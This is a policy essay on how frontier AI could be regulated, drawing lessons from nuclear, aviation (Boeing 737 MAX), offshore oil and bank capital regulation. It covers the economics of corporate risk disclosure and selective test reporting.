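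An independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament concluded in 2012 that the Fukushima disaster was man-made, and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. As one example, it cited a decision in the early 1990s that plants did not need to prepare for a long loss of all power. The Nuclear Safety Commission, which was formally an outside check on the regulator, had asked the power companies to help write the justification.

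The Nuclear Regulation Authority replaced both bodies in September 2012. It is attached to the environment ministry but makes its own decisions on safety. In principle, its staff may not move back to ministries that promote nuclear power. Without this rule, officials who expected to return to a ministry would have a reason not to offend it, even after the reorganisation. Japan also wrote stricter safety standards and applied them to existing reactors. The first reactor to meet them restarted in August 2015, and this caution led to years of extra fuel imports.

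### Safety management in aviation

The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets international rules for aviation. Annex 19 to its founding treaty has covered safety management since 2013. It requires each state to run a safety programme and to set an acceptable level of safety performance, which the state tracks with indicators and targets such as the rate of serious incidents.

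Airlines, airports, air traffic services and aircraft manufacturers run *safety management systems*. Each system has four parts:

- a safety policy, with managers who answer for it
- a process for finding hazards and reducing their risks
- checks on whether the measures work
- training and communication

The authority decides whether a company's system is acceptable and keeps it under supervision. This is management-based regulation with a public target above it.

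A country can meet its overall aviation safety target even if one type of aircraft is dangerous. Suppose airlines make 40 million flights a year, and a new type of aircraft makes 500,000 of them and crashes twice. Its rate is four crashes per million flights, which is very high by modern standards, but those crashes add only 0.05 per million to the overall rate. States therefore also need design rules and a separate approval for each type of aircraft. Similarly, an AI regulator could not rely on an industry-wide count of incidents to judge whether a new AI model was safe.

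Aviation also separates accident investigation from regulation. International rules require investigators to be independent of the aviation authority, since the authority's own mistakes may have contributed to a crash. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board regularly criticises the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) but cannot issue rules itself.

### Delegated assessment at the FAA

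The FAA writes design rules for aircraft and decides whether an aircraft meets them, but it has never had enough engineers to examine every part. It uses *delegated assessment*, an arrangement in which a regulator lets the regulated firm's own staff make findings on its behalf. For a large manufacturer such as Boeing, the process runs roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer applies for a certificate. For a new version of an old aircraft, it applies to amend the existing certificate, and parts of the design that have not changed can often stay under older rules.
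2. The FAA and the manufacturer agree which rules apply and how the manufacturer will show that the design meets them. They record this in certification plans.
3. The FAA decides which findings to make itself and which to delegate.
4. The manufacturer's engineers carry out the tests and write the safety assessments.
5. For delegated items, other employees of the manufacturer, known as authorised representatives, decide for the FAA whether the evidence is good enough.
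6. An FAA office supervises the representatives and can take work back.
7. The FAA issues the certificate.

In the fifth step, authorised representatives have the same conflict of interest as any assessor who works inside a company. Boeing had about 1,500 of these representatives, and a few dozen FAA staff supervised them.

Delegation can also grow during a project. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA initially delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans for the Boeing 737 MAX (32%). By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91 (87%). Some growth is normal as a design matures and the regulator gains confidence, but the delegated work included approving the safety assessment for the part of the flight controls that later caused two crashes.

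Congress had pressed the FAA to delegate more work to manufacturers' representatives in a law enacted on 5 October 2018, 24 days before the first of those crashes.

### What the FAA did not learn about the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX was the twelfth new version of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. Boeing wanted it to fly so much like its predecessor that airlines would not have to retrain pilots in a simulator. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1m per plane if Southwest's pilots needed that training.

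The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in certain manoeuvres. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved part of the tail to push the nose down. At first it worked only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres, needed two kinds of sensor reading and could move the tail surface by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to lower speeds and allowed it to move the surface by 2.5 degrees on the reading of a single sensor.

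In 2020, the inspector general found that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents describing this change to MCAS. The FAA's flight test staff knew about the change, but the certification engineers and the officials who set the training requirements said they did not. Boeing also asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training officials about MCAS. A jury later acquitted one of the pilots of fraud.

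Other warnings stayed within Boeing. Business Jet Traveler reports that an authorised representative at the company raised concerns internally in 2016, including about repeated MCAS activation. The representative did not tell the FAA, and Boeing did not change the design enough to deal with the problem. A Boeing test pilot had also taken about ten seconds to respond to an MCAS activation in a simulator and considered the outcome catastrophic, whereas federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds.

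The FAA certified the aircraft on 8 March 2017. On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air flight crashed into the Java Sea, and on 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed near Addis Ababa. The two crashes killed 346 people. In both, MCAS responded to a false sensor reading by repeatedly pushing the nose down.

Missing information explains only part of what went wrong, because the FAA also made a poor decision when it had an alarming risk assessment. After the first crash, it estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. It reminded pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The second crash happened about three months after the estimate.

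The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blamed the 737 MAX crashes on faulty engineering assumptions, Boeing's lack of openness and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA, which it attributed to regulatory capture. It also found that the aircraft's chief project engineer had approved the MCAS software without fully understanding it. This complicates the view that the company knows its system best, because the person who approved the software lacked knowledge that individual engineers at Boeing had.

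Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the rules. The committee replied that if a compliant aircraft model could crash twice in less than five months, the regulatory system was flawed. Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, so its language about regulatory capture deserves some caution. But a 2019 technical review by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities had found that the FAA did not know enough about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing's proposed certification work was adequate.

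An expert committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary reported in January 2020 that the certification system was effective overall and advised keeping delegation. Commercial flying had become extremely safe while the FAA was delegating heavily, and the agency could not have replaced 1,500 specialists quickly. These are reasonable grounds for keeping some delegation, but not for delegating the assessment of a new system that can push an aircraft's nose down.

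The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 kept delegation and changed its terms:

- Manufacturers have to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including changes to systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command.
- The FAA approves the individual employees who act for it, and assigns its own advisers to them.
- Managers face penalties if they interfere with those employees' work.
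- The FAA has to review critical design features, and the assumptions about how pilots will react to them, before it may delegate findings about them.
- Large manufacturers must have safety management systems.

Disclosure would probably have mattered most in the MCAS case, since the FAA could not have taken back a decision it did not know was important. The reforms did not solve Boeing's wider problems. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted its bolts. The failure was in manufacturing rather than design certification, and investigators criticised both Boeing and the FAA's inspections.

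### Piper Alpha

Britain's Department of Energy had to both encourage North Sea oil production and police its safety. In 1980 an official committee led by the engineer J. H. Burgoyne advised leaving safety with the department. Two trade unionists on the committee dissented and wanted the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) to take over.

On 6 July 1988 the night shift on the Piper Alpha platform started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Leaking gas exploded, the fire then burst large gas pipelines, and 167 people died. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry, which reported in 1990 with 106 recommendations. The platform's work permits should have told the night shift about the valve, but staff had not been following the permit system properly. A government inspector had visited that June and did not notice the lapses. Cullen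 considered the inspections too superficial to test how well the company managed safety.

The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) took over offshore safety in 1991. Under regulations made the next year, an operator had to submit a safety case for each installation, and HSE had to accept it before the installation could operate. Earlier rules had largely specified what equipment companies must install. A platform could satisfy many of these rules without anyone having worked out whether its crew could survive a large fire. The operator now had to work this out and persuade HSE, which had no production targets.

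Cullen's reforms moved offshore safety regulation from the Department of Energy to HSE and required companies to submit safety cases. If only the regulator had changed, HSE's inspectors would have carried out the same kind of inspection as before. The Department would still have decided whether to shut down platforms whose output it was encouraging if the reforms had only introduced safety cases.

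### The Minerals Management Service

The United States kept the combined arrangement for another 20 years. The Minerals Management Service, part of the Interior Department, leased seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year from them and enforced safety rules on their rigs. Holding up drilling for safety checks therefore also delayed the income.

Safety work was thinly staffed. An Interior Department review in 2010 counted 55 inspectors for about 3,000 production facilities in the Gulf of Mexico, or about one for every 55 facilities. On the Pacific coast, five inspectors covered 23 facilities. The department's inspector general also found that staff at a Gulf office had accepted gifts from oil companies, and that one inspector had examined a company's platforms while negotiating a job with it.

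On 20 April 2010 a BP well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico and killed 11 workers. The crew had misread a pressure test that should have shown whether the well was sealed. The federal regulator, the Minerals Management Service, had no rule requiring the test or specifying how to do it. The presidential commission investigating the disaster found that pressure for revenue had weakened safety regulation and that the agency lacked money and expertise. The agency had considered requiring companies to have safety management plans since the early 1990s, but the industry resisted and the plans stayed voluntary.

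The Interior Secretary ordered the agency's break-up within a month of the accident. By October 2011 separate offices handled leasing, safety and revenue. The commission had wanted a safety agency with more protection from politics, including a fixed-term director, but the leasing and safety bureaus reported to the same assistant secretary. The department also introduced stricter rules on well design and made safety management plans compulsory.

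In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the new safety bureau's restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement. The bureau had a narrower mission than its predecessor but still lacked the expertise it needed.

### Do these cases support separation?

Histories of regulation concentrate on failures. Suppose 20 countries have one agency that both promotes and regulates an industry, 20 countries split those roles between two agencies, and two countries in each group have a disaster within 30 years. Someone who studied only the two disasters under combined agencies could describe both accurately and recommend separating the roles, even though 10% of the countries in each group had a disaster. To test that recommendation, researchers would need to look at combined agencies that had no disaster,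 and few people investigate those.

A clean record also proves little when accidents are rare. The worst accident at an American commercial reactor, at Three Mile Island, happened under the NRC, not the AEC, but far fewer reactors were running in the AEC's time. If a serious accident happens once every 1,000 reactor-years, an agency that oversees 100 reactor-years has a 90% chance of seeing none, even if it does its job badly. The AEC had also approved the construction of the Three Mile Island reactor, so it isn't obvious which agency is to blame.

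Separating a regulator from the promotion of its industry is not sufficient, because regulators separated in this way have still failed. Congress largely removed the promotion of aviation from the FAA's duties in 1996, more than 20 years before the FAA certified the 737 MAX. The agency still depended on Boeing for information and staff time, and according to the House committee it had been captured. Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission was outside the ministry that promoted nuclear power, but it let power companies write the reasons for its decisions.

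Governments also made several changes at once. Britain changed its offshore regulator and introduced safety cases, while Japan changed its nuclear regulator, its standards and its officials' careers. Nobody could therefore tell how much of any later improvement in safety came from separation. Companies frightened by a disaster may also have become more careful without any reform. Norway separated its offshore safety regulator from its resource management agency in 2004 without a recent disaster prompting it, so fear of a disaster is a less likely explanation there, but Norway is only one case.

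Evidence about how particular decisions were made is more useful than a count of accidents. The AEC opposed having authority over warm water discharges because it might make nuclear power less competitive, which would be evidence of a conflict of interest even if no American reactor had ever had an accident. The Burgoyne committee's dissenters objected to the conflict in Britain eight years before Piper Alpha, so they were not relying on hindsight. TEPCO's tsunami calculation and the Boeing representative's concerns also came before the disasters. In both cases someone in the company had relevant evidence, and the regulator received it too late or not at all.

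These examples support two remedies. One is to move the jobs of promoting the industry and collecting revenue from it out of the safety regulator and into a separate agency. This removes a reason for the regulator to go easy on companies and lets outsiders see which agency is arguing for what, but the two agencies then have to share information that one agency already had. The other is to require companies to disclose design changes and bad test results, since even a regulator with no interest in the industry's success can be unaware of them. Disclosure was the more important remedy in the MCAS case.

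The governments involved also all left risk management to companies. They demanded more proof that companies were doing it well, but none gave inspectors the job of running reactors, designing aircraft or maintaining platforms. Since nobody tried giving inspectors that work, this doesn't show that doing so would fail, but governments under great public pressure to act evidently saw little to gain from it.

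The AEC's history is a good reason not to ask one agency both to attract frontier AI companies to a country and to judge whether their models are safe. A government that has already done this can move the safety staff to a separate agency before the industry becomes harder to confront. The 737 MAX suggests that governments should also require developers to report important changes made after the regulator has seen a safety assessment. Boeing redesigned MCAS a year before the aircraft was certified, whereas an AI developer can give a model new tools or remove a restriction in an afternoon, when millions of people are already using it.

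## Can a regulator rely on risk estimates from the firm it regulates?

A duty to report design changes, like the one Congress imposed after the 737 MAX crashes, helps only if the company knows something worth reporting. Economists distinguish *hidden knowledge*, which one party has and the other lacks, from *hidden action*, which one party takes out of the other's sight. A bad test result that a developer keeps to itself is hidden knowledge. Hidden action includes how hard the developer looked for dangers and how many it fixed.

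A law against withholding knowledge can require a developer to hand over every result it has, but it does little about hidden action, such as cutting tests short. A developer that tested for a week, when a proper search would have taken two months, can comply by handing over the few results it has.

Hidden action also makes a firm's good results hard to interpret. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) analysed an employer who can see a venture's profit but not how hard the manager worked. The manager's pay should rise with profit if higher profit is evidence of more effort. In risk assessment, a good result can be evidence of less effort, since a firm may list few dangers because its model is safe or because it searched carelessly. A regulator that rewards short lists will therefore reward careless searches as well as safe models.

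### When silence gives a company away

If buyers can't tell good products from bad ones, all of them sell at the same price, and sellers of bad products have good reason to hide their quality. Economists call this the lemons problem. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) showed that the problem can disappear when sellers can prove their claims.

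In one example, a seller has a box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and can choose how much to reveal, but may not lie. If the label reads "at least six apples", a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If the seller writes nothing, the buyer concludes that the box is empty.

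The general argument is short:

1. A seller can always prove the product's true quality and get the price it deserves, so no seller will accept less.
2. If sellers of different quality all make the same vague statement, buyers will pay each of them no more than the group's average is worth.
3. That is less than the best product in the group is worth, so its seller does better by proving its quality.
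4. Once the best has left, the same reasoning applies to the next best, until only the worst is left.

Milgrom reached the same result independently, using what he called persuasion games. One of his examples was a regulated firm trying to influence a regulator. Suppose the only law is one against lying. Four developers have models with risks of 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 4%, and the regulator knows these figures but not whose they are. If all four stay silent, the regulator should assume the average for each, about 1.9%, so the developers at 0.5% and 1% would rather prove that their risks are lower. The average of the other two is 3%, so the developer at 2% also discloses its risk, and the regulator can work out that the silent one has the 4% model.

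In one version of Milgrom's model, a company's best response is to disclose everything, because the regulator can assume the worst about whatever is missing. This holds only if communication is free and the regulator can detect that the company is withholding something. In another version, the company reports only its most favourable information.

### Why it fails for frontier AI

In Grossman's model, the buyer knows that the seller has counted the apples, so the buyer can take silence as a sign that the count is low. A regulator may not know whether a developer has measured a risk, and a developer that reports no estimate may simply not have made one.

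Suppose half of all new models have a risk of 0.2% and half have a risk of 1.2%, and the public limit is 1%. Only half the developers have measured their model's risk. Out of 100 developers, 25 find a risk of 0.2% and say so, while the other 75 are silent. Of those, 50 don't know their risk, which is 0.7% on average, and 25 know theirs is 1.2%. The average for the silent group is (50 × 0.7% + 25 × 1.2%) / 75, or about 0.87%. If the regulator judges silent developers by this average, it will allow all 75 releases, including 25 by developers who know their models are over the limit.

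A developer may also choose not to test its model. In this example, it can release an untested model because a 0.7% risk is within the limit. If it tests the model and finds 0.2%, it gains nothing, since it could have released the model anyway. If it finds 1.2%, it has to stop or hide the result. A duty to report every result makes testing even less attractive, because the developer can no longer hide a bad one. The regulator can change this by treating untested models as dangerous, provided that it has the power to block their release. Without that power, the developer loses nothing if the regulator distrusts it, unlike a seller whose customer can refuse to buy.

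Evidence about AI is also hard to check. Grossman limited his argument to facts that are easy to communicate and verify, such as the weight of a diamond. A doctor's research on ulcers is harder to communicate, because a patient might need four years of medical training to understand it. The doctor could instead claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, but nobody could verify this because "best" is too vague. A developer's statement that its safeguards make severe misuse unlikely is more like the doctor's claim to be the best than the diamond's weight. An official can confirm a model's score on a test, but it is much harder to establish what that score implies for the public.

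Grossman's answer for products of this kind was a warranty. Buyers may be unable to judge how well a car is built, but they can see when it breaks down, so they will suspect a seller who refuses to cover breakdowns. The equivalent for frontier AI would be a developer's promise to pay for any disaster its model causes. But as in the offshore example, bankruptcy would cap the company's loss, so a reckless developer could make that promise almost as readily as a careful one.

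### Reporting only the passes

A developer can mislead a regulator without making a false statement, by reporting only the tests its model passes. Suppose an unsafe model has a 20% chance of passing a safety test, and the developer runs five independent tests. The chance that the model fails all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the developer has a 67% chance of getting at least one pass to report. If it had to report all five results, the chance that it could report five passes would be about 1 in 3,000.

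How much a firm misleads the regulator by reporting only its best result depends on how often safe models pass the test. Say safe models pass 90% of the time, unsafe models pass 20% of the time, and half of all models are unsafe. After one pass on a single agreed test, the chance that the model is unsafe falls from 50% to 18%. If the pass was the best of five, the chance is still 40%. A regulator that doesn't know about the other four tests will think the model is less than half as risky as it is.

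Selective reporting also harms honest developers. A regulator that suspects every developer of running five tests and reporting only the best result will discount every pass, including one from a developer that ran a single test and reported it. That developer has good reason to welcome rules that would let it prove it ran only one test.

Real tests are rarely fully independent, because a model that fails for one reason will often fail again for the same reason. The 67% figure is therefore too high for exact repeats. But a developer can also change the prompt wording, the scoring method or the model version, and computer tests are easy to repeat. With 20 independent tries, the unsafe model would have a 99% chance of passing at least once.

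Retesting is legitimate when a developer has found and fixed a fault. The regulator still needs to see both the failure and the fix, partly because a developer can train a model to pass one test without making it much safer in general use.

### Making false reports unprofitable

Some developers may lie outright. Suppose a false report gains a company $2bn and the regulator catches 20% of such reports. The company expects to gain from lying unless

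20% × penalty > $2bn

so the penalty has to exceed $10bn. In general, it has to exceed the gain divided by the chance of detection. If the regulator also confiscates the $2bn when it catches the company, a further $8bn is enough, because the total loss is the same.

Governments often set penalties without this calculation. The EU's AI Act, for example, ties its maximum fines largely to turnover, which isn't directly related to the chance that a regulator will detect a false report. Raising a fine above what a company has to lose also adds no deterrence. If the company in the example were worth only $6bn, the regulator would have to catch at least a third of false reports, however large the fine. Improving detection is therefore often more useful than raising the fine.

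An auditor can improve detection by repeating only some of the tests. If a developer reports 50 results, five of which are false, an auditor who repeats ten chosen at random has a 69% chance of picking at least one false result. If a repeat reliably exposes a false result, the necessary penalty falls from $10bn to about $2.9bn.

Employees can help because they know things an auditor may never find. Suppose ten employees know that the firm's risk report is false, and each independently has a 2% chance of telling the regulator. The chance that at least one does is 18%. If legal protection against dismissal and other retaliation raised each person's chance to 10%, the combined chance would be 65%. People who work together usually influence each other, so the real gain could be smaller, but even a modest increase in each employee's willingness to report can matter a lot.

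To prevent selective reporting, the developer and the regulator should agree on the tests, the scoring and the version of the model before testing begins, and the developer should report every result, including those of tests it abandons. Registering tests in advance meets one of the conditions in Milgrom's argument, because the regulator can then see when a result is missing. A developer could still run the tests in secret beforehand, so auditors would also need access to its computer logs. The developer should also have to report unexpected findings that the agreed tests weren't designed to look for.

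Regulators should penalise a company for a false or missing report, not for reporting a bad result. Otherwise a company that finds a danger is worse off than one that never looks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of the 22 experts at a workshop raised the same problem about legal liability. If a developer discloses a danger before it has a remedy, the disclosure may be used against it, so it has a strong reason to suppress the information. These experts suggested safe harbours, which protect those who report in good faith. A safe harbour should not excuse a company that goes ahead with an unsafe release after reporting the danger, because companies could then use disclosure as permission for unsafe releases.

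Risk estimates rely more on judgement than test scores do, so they need other precautions. Koessler and colleagues suggest involving more assessors, including outsiders, or having a different person assess each step that leads to harm. For a biological attack, separate people would estimate how much a model helps with coming up with the idea, acquiring the material, producing it and so on. No single assessor could then easily steer the final figure. Dividing the work this way helps less if all the assessors have the same bias. If five people each estimated a probability 20% too low, the product of their estimates would be 67% too low.

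### Who decides when there is enough evidence?

Even a developer that reports everything honestly can choose when to stop testing. Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, modelled a firm that pays for research and always wants approval, and an evaluator who wants to approve only good products. Everybody sees the results as they come in. They compared three arrangements, which they matched to periods in American drug regulation:

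- **The firm decides.** It stops whenever it likes and makes one request, which the evaluator can only accept or reject. In the early 20th century, doctors and patients had to judge a new drug on whatever evidence was available at its launch.
- **The evaluator can wait.** It may refuse and hold out for more evidence, as the FDA increasingly could after 1938.
- **The evaluator commits itself.** It announces a standard of evidence before the research starts, as the FDA could after 1962.

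If the firm decides when to stop testing, it stops as soon as the evidence is just good enough for release. In the release example, a safe model was worth $10bn and a dangerous one cost $990bn, so the break-even risk was 1%. Suppose 90 of every 100 models are safe, testing is free, and developers stop when the estimated risk falls to 1%. All 90 safe models eventually reach that threshold. Some dangerous models also reach it after a run of lucky results. They make up 1% of the approved models, so about 0.9 of the 10 dangerous models, or one in 11, is approved.

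The 90 safe models bring the public $900bn and the 0.9 dangerous ones cost it $900bn, so on average the public gains nothing. If testing had continued until it was clear which models were safe, the public would have kept all $900bn. The developers stopped testing at the point that suited them, though none of them lied or hid a result.

Henry and Ottaviani found that the comparison largely reverses when research is expensive or delay is harmful. An evaluator who doesn't pay for research asks for too much of it, and firms then give up on products that further work would have shown to be good. The evaluator also ignores the firm's profits, which count as a gain to society in their model, and so can set too strict a standard. Letting the firm decide when to stop research may then be better for society, even though it lets through more harmful products.

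This is a serious argument against a regulator that keeps asking for one more test. How far it applies to a frontier model depends on how much a delay costs and how much harm it prevents. A clinical trial needs patients and may take years, while many tests of an AI model need only computers. If a week's delay costs $100m and reduces the expected harm by $1bn, the public should want the delay, even counting the developer's losses in full. If the worst a model could do is produce embarrassing text, the same delay would not be worth the cost.

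The model also presents developers more favourably than current practice warrants, because it assumes that somebody else decides whether to accept the product even when the firm controls the research. Without licensing, an AI developer may control both the testing and the release. A patient could refuse a doubtful medicine, but the victims of a cyberattack have no say in which AI models the attacker uses.

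They also find that, whatever the cost of research, a standard announced in advance is better for both sides than one the evaluator makes up as results arrive. An evaluator that commits in advance chooses a slightly more lenient standard to encourage firms to keep investigating, and it gets more evidence in return. Fixing tests in advance therefore has advantages beyond preventing selective reporting.

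Henry and Ottaviani assumed that the evaluator would not change its announced standard. They cite work by McClellan (2017) in which the evaluator does best by starting with a high standard and lowering it after bad results, so that the firm doesn't give up. Lowering the standard may make sense for a medicine that might still turn out to be useful, but it would be hard to justify for an AI model that has just shown signs of being dangerous. A developer could also always ask for the lower standard by saying it was about to stop testing.

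### Banks that measured their own risk

Bank regulators have widely let banks estimate their own risks. Banks must fund part of their lending with *capital*, shareholders' money that absorbs losses. Regulators set a minimum because banks have an incentive to take too much risk when deposit insurance or a government bailout may cover their losses.

The first international agreement on bank capital, reached by the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in 1988, put loans into broad groups with fixed capital requirements. From 2007 its successor, Basel II, let large banks use their own models. A bank estimated the probability that a borrower would default within a year, and a formula turned this into a *risk weight*. If the minimum capital is 8% of risk-weighted loans, a €100m loan needs €8m of capital at a weight of 100% and €4m at a weight of 50%, so a lower estimate of risk saves the bank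 money.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2015) describes how German supervisors checked banks' own risk estimates. A bank had to show that it had used a model for its own decisions for at least three years. Supervisors certified each model, inspected banks on site and required them to compare their predictions with actual defaults every year. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in the data applied to use their own models, but those 45 made about half the loans.

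Approval came one portfolio at a time, which created something close to an experiment. A company might borrow from two of these banks in the same year, and both would estimate the probability that it would default within a year. At one bank, the loan was in a portfolio that already used the new system, so a lower estimate reduced the capital requirement. At the other, the portfolio was still awaiting approval, so the estimate did not affect the requirement.

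In the 2021 version of *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig found that banks that could gain from a low risk estimate reported estimates 22% to 29% lower than other banks did for the same company in the same year. The difference was enough to cut their capital requirements by 12.5% to 17.5%.

The averages for all loans by the 45 banks, from the 2015 version, point the same way:

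| Loans in 2008–2012 | Bank's model sets the capital | Fixed rules set the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted yearly default rate | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 2.1% to 3.0% | 1.9% to 2.6% |
| Average risk weight | 49.0% | 61.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.9% | 7.7% |

On average, the loans that looked safer to the regulator defaulted more often. Behn and colleagues calculate that the capital requirement for the model-based loans would have been €34.7bn (76%) higher if supervisors had used actual default rates instead of the banks' estimates.

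The underreporting seems hard to explain as an honest mistake. The data begin in a financial crisis, when such mistakes are more likely, but the bias persisted through the recovery, and the same banks' estimates were not too low where capital didn't depend on them. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans they reported as safer, which suggests that they knew about the risk. Market power could explain some of that difference in interest, but not why underreporting was worse at banks that were short of capital, or for borrowers whose reported risk was already so low that a small further reduction in the estimate saved a lot of capital.

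When an existing loan moved to the new system, the estimate didn't change significantly. The problem was worse for new loans, and worst where banks had the most freedom over their models. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people have a reason to aim at it. The results don't show that banks deliberately falsified the figures. A bank with a hundred models and thousands of settings could reach a convenient estimate through many small choices, each of which an inspector might accept.

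### The case for internal models, and the floor

Fixed rules also have drawbacks. If every company loan requires the same capital, a bank has a reason to choose a risky borrower who offers a higher interest rate over a very safe one. Internal models were meant to remove this incentive, and banks know things about their borrowers that a regulator's table leaves out.

In the German study, banks that adopted the models increased their lending by about 9% relative to other banks. The increase was largest for borrowers with low estimated risk, as the regulators had intended. Behn and colleagues didn't weigh the benefits of that lending against the extra danger to the banks, so the study doesn't show that introducing the models made society worse off. They also acknowledge other interpretations of their results. Their evidence is strongest for the narrower claim that estimates became less accurate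 when banks could profit from them.

More supervision may not stop firms from giving regulators biased risk estimates. German supervisors could inspect the banks, see their models and refuse approval, but they still received biased figures. Behn and colleagues cite work by Glaeser and Shleifer, who argued that a cruder rule can be better than a precise one that officials can't enforce.

The Basel Committee later compromised. Basel III kept internal models, but in December 2017 the committee agreed on an *output floor*, which prevents a bank's total risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of the figure under the standard rules. If the standard rules give €100bn and a bank's own models give €60bn, the bank has to use €72.5bn. With an 8% capital requirement, it then needs €5.8bn of capital instead of €4.8bn. A 2024 EU law phases the floor in, from 50% in 2025 to 72.5% in 2030.

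A floor on capital requirements limits how much a bank can gain from a low risk estimate, because once the bank reaches the floor, lowering the estimate further doesn't reduce the capital it must hold. Banks above the floor still have an incentive to underestimate their risk, and a bank whose loans really are very safe has to hold more capital than it needs. Requiring the extra capital is reasonable if supervisors can't tell such a bank from one that only claims to be safe.

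### Can anyone check an AI developer's estimates?

Bank supervisors could at least compare predictions with results. If 50,000 borrowers each have a predicted default rate of 1.8%, about 900 should default in a year. If 1,250 do, the model is probably wrong, unless a slump has hit many borrowers at once.

A regulator cannot check a developer's estimates of catastrophic risk from frontier AI against past outcomes because, as with nuclear accidents, a clean record is weak evidence of safety when the event is rare. If developers put each model's chance of causing a disaster at 0.5% and the true chance is 2%, there is still a 13% chance that 100 releases pass without one. Jackson and colleagues contrast this with flood risk, where analysts can compare a flood model's predictions with flood records. Waiting for similar records on AI disasters would defeat the purpose of estimating the risk.

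The comparison with banking is more worrying than reassuring. German banks underreported defaults, even though these are common and supervisors could count them. AI developers estimate the risk of disasters that are too rare to count, and may have more to gain from a low figure. But a developer whose model causes a disaster could lose its business, whereas an extra default is a minor loss for a bank. That might make developers more careful, but it would not make them count losses to others.

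Some parts of an AI risk estimate are easier to check than the whole. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing a risk model with experiments, such as studies of how much an AI system helps novice hackers. If a developer assumes that its model raises their success rate from 10% to 15%, and a trial finds that the rate rises to 30%, the regulator can reject the assumption without waiting for a real attack. Developers could also publish forecasts of frequent problems, such as how often users will get past a safeguard in the next three months. A bad record on these would be a reason to distrust the developer's forecasts of rare problems, but a good record would be weaker evidence for trusting them, because forecasting everyday misuse takes different knowledge from forecasting a catastrophe.

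Scenarios missing from an estimate are harder to deal with. The workshop's participants thought that many current estimates may be lower bounds, because they cover only some of the ways things could go wrong. Suppose a developer finds a 0.4% risk across the scenarios it studied, and those scenarios account for half of the total risk. The total is then 0.8%, but a regulator could not discover this by checking the 0.4% figure. A regulator that uses estimates to enforce a limit should therefore ask which scenarios each one leaves out.

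Some participants wanted developers to supply the basic risk models and outsiders to test, challenge and extend them with their own information. This would use the developer's knowledge without treating its estimate as final. It would also allow something like the German comparison, in which someone who gains nothing from a low estimate assesses the same AI model's risk. Two assessors can disagree in good faith, but if developers' estimates are lower in case after case, the regulator has evidence of bias without having to wait for a disaster.

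A regulator can also look at what a company does when its own interests are at stake, just as the interest rates the German banks charged reflected how risky they thought their borrowers were. A developer might report a low risk of dangerous behaviour but refuse to give the model access to its own sensitive systems. The reason could be innocent, such as the product being untested, but the developer should have to explain it.

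A regulator could also adopt an equivalent of banking's output floor by requiring basic safeguards, such as protection against theft and monitoring for misuse, for every model above a certain capability, however low the developer's risk estimate. Developers could use their own estimates to decide which safeguards to add. Some models would end up with safeguards they don't need, and the floor would soon be too low for newer models if the regulator didn't update it. But a developer that underestimated its risk, by mistake or deliberately, would still have some protection in place.

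## Who holds each role in frontier AI today?

By December 2026, no government had set a numerical limit on the probability that a frontier model causes a catastrophe. The European Union requires developers to assess and reduce the most severe risks but leaves them to propose how much risk is acceptable. The United States and Britain have no national law that sets such a limit or requires permission before release. China requires companies to satisfy a regulator before offering a chatbot to the public, but most of the regulator's tests concern the content of the chatbot's answers.

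| Jurisdiction | Sets acceptable risk | Assesses the risk | Manages the risk | Can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | The developer, with written reasons if it follows the EU's code | The developer; the EU's AI Office can run its own evaluation | The developer | The developer; the European Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn |
| California and New York | The developer, in a published framework | The developer | The developer | The developer |
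| US federal government | The developer | The developer; a federal centre tests some models by agreement | The developer | The developer |
| United Kingdom | The developer | The developer; a government institute tests some models by agreement | The developer | The developer |
| China | The state, for services open to the public | The company, then the regulator | The company | The company or the regulator |

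The last column covers only laws and policies written for AI. A court or a consumer regulator might stop a product under general law, but usually only after it has hurt someone.

### The EU's code of practice

The *EU AI Act* applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with *systemic risk*, meaning a risk that comes from a model's most advanced capabilities and could spread widely enough to affect the EU as a whole. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 55 requires the developers of these models to test them with state-of-the-art methods, assess and mitigate systemic risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers.

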